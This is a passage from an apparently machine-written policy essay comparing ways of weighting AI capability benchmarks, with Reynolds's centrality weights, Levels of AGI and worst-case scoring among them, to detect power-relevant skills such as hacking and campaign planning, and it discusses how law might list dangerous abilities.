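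The current scores can't be combined into a reliable correlation, partly because they don't share a human standard. The Remote Labor Index compares an AI system with one paid professional, while Metaculus compares a team of bots with a team of ten people. AISI counts successful attacks, and Payne's models compete only against each other. A system could beat the human standard in forecasting and miss it in freelance work simply because the forecasting standard is lower.

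Correlations between tests are also unreliable when only a few models are compared. With two models, the correlation between any two tests is always perfect, either positive or negative, unless the models tie. With five models and a measured correlation of 0.7, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.98, so the true correlation could be negative or almost perfect. With 30 models and the same measured correlation, the interval narrows to between about 0.45 and 0.85.

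A better study would therefore test 30 or more models from several companies, all released within a few months of each other, so that general progress over time could not produce the correlation by itself. Each model would attempt a broad set of paid tasks and a set of power-relevant tasks, with the same budget and with safeguards off. Professionals would attempt the same tasks with the same time and tools. The tests would have to be hard enough to separate the models. The two Astra models can no longer be told apart by their success rates on Zero Energy, although their times and costs still differ. AISI expects to test other companies' models. Those tests could show whether Fable 5.2, which scored nearly twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on freelance projects, is also better at hacking.

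A correlation would be consistent with both the deep and the contingent explanations. To tell them apart, a developer could take one model, train a copy only on commercial work such as accounting and contracts, and measure both versions' skill at hacking, persuasion and planning. If the copy improved at all three, learning paid work would also build power-relevant skills. If it improved only at accounting and contracts, anyone worried about power would have to test for power-relevant skills directly. Repeating the whole study every few months would also show how long before or after paid work each power-relevant skill reaches human level.

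## What weights could replace or supplement market prices?

Nobody has yet run such a study, so a market-weighted score can't safely replace a test of hacking or campaign planning. The weights could instead come from outside the market. Researchers have proposed several sources, mostly to measure intelligence better rather than to warn about power. We can check each proposal against Strategist, the hypothetical system that fails every commercial task but outperforms people at every power-relevant one. If Strategist gets an unremarkable score on a measure, that measure is a poor warning of danger.

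### Ten abilities at 10 per cent each

Hendrycks and colleagues give equal weight to ten mental abilities. They chose these from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides intelligence into broad abilities such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Psychologists built the theory from a century of data on human test results. Each of the ten abilities contributes 10 per cent of an "AGI score", and a system that scores 100 per cent matches a well-educated adult.

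GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. Much stronger models have come out since, but the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives no newer scores.

They rejected economic value as a criterion because a narrow product can earn a lot of money. The iPhone has brought in billions of dollars, but nobody thinks it is generally intelligent. This is a good argument against the $100 billion profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on, but not against the Charter's definition, because an iPhone can't outperform people at most paid work.

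Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, and acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. They also had to weight the skills within each ability. Planning makes up 1 per cent of the total, the same as speed with a mouse pointer. To answer their sample planning question, an AI must plan a 14-day trip to three European cities that includes meeting a friend in Bucharest.

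The score also caps the credit for each ability. GPT-5 received the full 10 per cent for mathematics, so a model that could prove the hardest open theorems would receive no more. On the planning test, a system that could plan a war better than any general would score at most one point more than a system that couldn't plan a holiday. Strategist might do well on reasoning and knowledge, but a good tax adviser would too, so those scores might not distinguish them.

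### Weighting abilities by how central they are

Reynolds (2025) argues in *From Checklists to Clusters* that giving all abilities equal weight is a strong claim about how much each one matters, not a neutral choice. For example, a slow system can still learn, but one that retains nothing new can't build on experience. Reynolds treats general intelligence as a "homeostatic property cluster", a philosophers' term for traits that causal processes hold together, like those of a biological species. On this view, abilities that do more to hold the cluster together should get more weight.

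An ability's weight is

w = λ × g + (1 − λ) × s

where *g* reflects how closely the ability correlates with general intelligence in people, *s* reflects how much other abilities seem to depend on it, and λ is how far the evaluator trusts the human data. Both *g* and *s* sum to one across the ten abilities. Reynolds varies λ from 0.6 to 0.9 and recommends publishing the whole range of scores that results.

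In Reynolds's sample report, an imaginary system scores 58 per cent with equal weights and between 52 and 61 per cent with centrality weights. Reynolds doesn't give the figures behind that range, but a system that scored 64 per cent using *g* alone and 34 per cent using *s* alone, for example, would fit it. Its score would be 0.6 × 64 + 0.4 × 34 = 52 at λ = 0.6 and 0.9 × 64 + 0.1 × 34 = 61 at λ = 0.9. Changing λ would move the score by 9 points although the system's abilities stayed the same.

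Reynolds also offers an example set of weights, which we can apply to GPT-5's results.

| Ability | Equal weight | Reynolds's example weight | GPT-5's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 10% | 14% | 70% |
| General knowledge | 10% | 13% | 90% |
| Mathematics | 10% | 13% | 100% |
| Reading and writing | 10% | 12% | 100% |
| Working memory | 10% | 12% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 10% | 8% | 40% |
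| Auditory processing | 10% | 8% | 60% |
| Long-term memory storage | 10% | 7% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| Speed | 10% | 6% | 30% |
| **GPT-5's total** | **57%** | **64%** | |

GPT-5 gains 7 points, mainly because the new weights are higher for mathematics, writing and knowledge. But they reduce the weight of long-term memory storage, the ability that Reynolds uses to argue against equal weights. A system that was perfect at everything else but could store no new memories would score 90 per cent with equal weights and 93 per cent with the new ones.

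Reynolds describes the weights as illustrative and open to revision, so this is easy to fix. But it points to a problem with borrowing weights from human data. Almost everyone can form new memories, so correlations measured in healthy people are weak evidence of what happens to a mind that can't.

The better part of the proposal is to replace the human data with experiments on AI systems, in which researchers would weaken one ability at a time and measure how far the others fall. A defence ministry could adapt the method by disabling a system's skills one at a time in a war game and counting how often its side still wins. This would measure how much each skill contributes to winning, but only in that game and against that opponent.

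### Percentiles of people

*Levels of AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), ranks systems by how they compare with adults who have the skill each task requires. For English writing, that means only literate, fluent speakers. A "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. The top level, superintelligence, requires outperforming everyone.

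These percentiles set the pass mark for each task but don't determine how much weight each task gets. Testing for "most cognitive tasks" requires a task distribution just as testing for "most economically valuable work" does, and Morris and colleagues leave the choice of distribution to future test designers.

"Levels of AGI" credits OpenAI's Charter with defining AGI by ability and offering a possible yardstick, but raises two objections. The first is that some tasks that require intelligence, such as those involving artistic creativity or emotional intelligence, may have no clear economic value, though markets may count these indirectly, since creative people write books and emotional intelligence may help a chief executive. The second is that a definition based on economic value seems to require deployment, although a capable system might stay unused for legal, ethical or social reasons.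 This second objection is stronger against measuring AI by its earnings than against the Charter.

Morris and colleagues match the threshold in OpenAI's Charter to the "Exceptional" level. If they are right, beating a typical professional in GDPval falls well short of that threshold.

*Levels of AGI* also has a separate column for narrow systems, so an evaluator could classify Strategist as superhuman within its field. But the chess program Stockfish has the same classification. The label shows how good a system is at its speciality but not whether that speciality matters. Morris and colleagues do warn of the danger that a system might acquire strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning.

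Google DeepMind published a successor in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, including learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). It reports a system's percentile on each faculty and doesn't add the results together. Shane Legg, a co-author, had earlier developed a measure with Hutter that depended on weighting some environments more than others. Evaluators still need weights within each faculty to combine the results of several tests.

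The comparison group has also changed, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. This would be a poor standard for specialised skills. If one adult in 200 can break into a protected server, a system at the 99.5th percentile might be no better than the least skilled of them. Burnell and colleagues avoid some of this problem by testing general faculties rather than trades, and they consider tests of real work a necessary complement. Many of the tests they need don't exist yet. A company post by Burnell and Kelly (2026), also called *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to build them.

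### Only as general as its weakest task

Of Burnell and colleagues' two higher benchmarks, one requires a system to score above the human median on all ten faculties, and the other requires it to score at the 99th percentile on all ten. If people's scores on the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, one in 11 would be. A system that meets the median benchmark is therefore more consistently capable than the great majority of people.

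*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a stricter method that groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use. A system's score in each family is its worst result. To reach a given level, the system must pass the threshold in every family.

Taken to its limit, this becomes the worst-case rule, under which a system's score is simply its lowest score on any task:

score = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

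The rule is attractive because it seems to end the argument over weights. By Majumdar's theorem, it amounts to requiring success under every possible distribution. Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison of a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts also supports the rule on practical grounds, although they add up their own scores.

But Majumdar rejects worst-case scoring, because adding one task chosen to make a system fail can determine the whole score. Suppose a system scores 90 on 999 tasks and 5 on one other. Its average is 89.9 and its worst-case score is 5. If it improves to 100 on the 999 tasks, its average rises to 99.9 but its worst-case score stays at 5. Anyone who wants to deny that a system is general only has to find one task it can't do. No human would pass either, since nobody can do every job.

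Measurement error also lowers a score based on a system's worst result, and the effect grows with the number of tests. Suppose a system's true score is 70 on every test, and each test has a typical error of 5 points. The lowest of ten results would be about 62 on average, and the lowest of 1,000 would be about 54.

A geometric mean penalises weakness less severely than the worst-case rule. Reynolds uses one to combine three measures of how well abilities hold up over time and under stress. Results of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.67 but a geometric mean of 0.55. However, any penalty for weakness makes Strategist harder to detect because it lowers Strategist's score. Under the worst-case rule, Strategist scores zero because it can't keep accounts, which is the same score a pocket calculator gets.

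### Grading the definitions

Aguilera Briones compares definitions of AGI by how well they would let independent judges settle whether a system qualifies. The method comes from design science, which develops tools for a stated purpose and evaluates how well they serve it. Aguilera Briones grades an example of each type of definition on the five criteria that the Charter only partly meets.

| Type of definition | Testable | Requires breadth | Clear on autonomy | Clear standard of comparison | Stable over time |
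|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than humans at many tasks | partial | low | low | low | low |
| Economic (the Charter) | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| *Levels of AGI* | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| Efficiency at learning new tasks | high | high | partial | high | partial |

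The last type comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, who tests systems on puzzles they have not prepared for.

The framework also records who wrote a definition, who benefits from it, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it, and who may change it. The Charter does poorly on these points. OpenAI wrote it and could gain from declaring AGI early to raise money or late to avoid regulation. The Charter appoints nobody to certify the result and provides no outside check or appeal.

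Aguilera Briones nevertheless defends economic definitions because they directly measure AI's effect on work. This is a good reason to keep a market-weighted score for questions about jobs, but a much weaker reason to use it for questions about war.

The grades also depend on what a definition is for. Aguilera Briones notes that a definition meant to trigger precautions could reasonably accept false alarms, but one meant to settle disputes could not. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues shares the best grades in the table, yet its ceiling and its 1 per cent weight for planning make it poor at detecting Strategist. Aguilera Briones also refuses to combine the five grades because a total would hide the disagreements the framework is meant to reveal.

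### Several scores side by side

Evaluators could treat AI systems the same way, publishing one market-weighted score for paid work and a separate score for each class of power-relevant task, such as hacking, persuasion and campaign planning. Three invented systems show what evaluators could miss if they used a single total.

| | Office | Intruder | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 85 | 20 | 55 |
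| Hacking | 20 | 95 | 55 |
| Persuasion | 30 | 30 | 55 |
| Campaign planning | 15 | 40 | 55 |
| **Market-weighted total** (97% paid work, 1% for each of the others) | **83** | **21** | **55** |
| **Equal-weight total** | **38** | **46** | **55** |
| **Worst-case score** | **15** | **20** | **55** |

Intruder comes first on none of the totals and ranks last of the three on the market-weighted one, but anyone who reads the separate results will see its hacking score of 95. GPT-6 Astra is a real, less extreme example. It did far better against AISI's simulated company network than on freelance projects, and averaging the two results would obscure both.

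Even with separate scores, evaluators would have to decide how high a score in each class should cause alarm, and setting those thresholds requires some of the same judgements as setting weights. A government that set a low threshold for hacking and a high one for persuasion would in effect be treating hacking as the greater danger.

An alarm that goes off when any one score is high enough will also produce more false alarms. Five independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, would have a 23 per cent chance of producing at least one. That may be acceptable if the alarm leads to a closer inspection, but not if it leads to a ban. The alarm could also miss a dangerous system, because a system might stay below every threshold and still be dangerous if its hacking and persuasion work well together.

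A list of classes also gives no weight to anything outside it. For example, Strategist would stand out in a report that covered campaign planning, but a system that could only find submarines would not.

### Lists of abilities in law

A legislature could regulate AI systems that have a high overall score or those that have particular abilities. Reynolds suggests tiers based on overall scores. The lowest tier would bring extra monitoring for systems with both a centrality-weighted score above 60 per cent and a stability index above 0.75. The highest would apply above 90 per cent and 0.9. Reynolds calls these numbers templates, but they matter less than the requirement that a system exceed both thresholds. A system that excels at hacking but scores 40 per cent overall would escape every tier.

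Requiring breadth would also give developers an easy way to avoid regulation. Under a worst-case rule, a company could keep its model's score near zero by leaving the model unable to process sound. Under a market-weighted rule, it could lower the score by leaving the model bad at several well-paid jobs its customers didn't need.

A law based on listed abilities would instead join them with "or", so it would apply to any system that could, for example, engineer a pandemic pathogen or attack a power grid, whatever else the system could do. The types of AI that Hendrycks and colleagues define separately from AGI could serve as a first draft of the list. This option deals with Strategist more directly than the others do.

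AI companies' safety frameworks already work roughly like this, but the companies set the thresholds themselves. Aguilera Briones finds that OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision under its framework. Anthropic's policy includes a public record of changes and a goal of outside review, but the company still certifies its own results. A law could assign these decisions to someone with no financial stake in the outcome.

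The wording would be difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of Cyberwarfare AI refers to "sophisticated, multi-stage" campaigns against critical infrastructure, and a court would need to know how sophisticated and how many stages. Narrowing the definition to exclude ordinary security tools could make it miss new kinds of attack. A regulator could publish tests and pass marks to settle this, as long as it kept the test questions secret so that developers couldn't train models on them.

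Lists also go out of date. Legislators could let a regulator add abilities without a new law, but the regulator would need advice from people who understand how wars and coups succeed.
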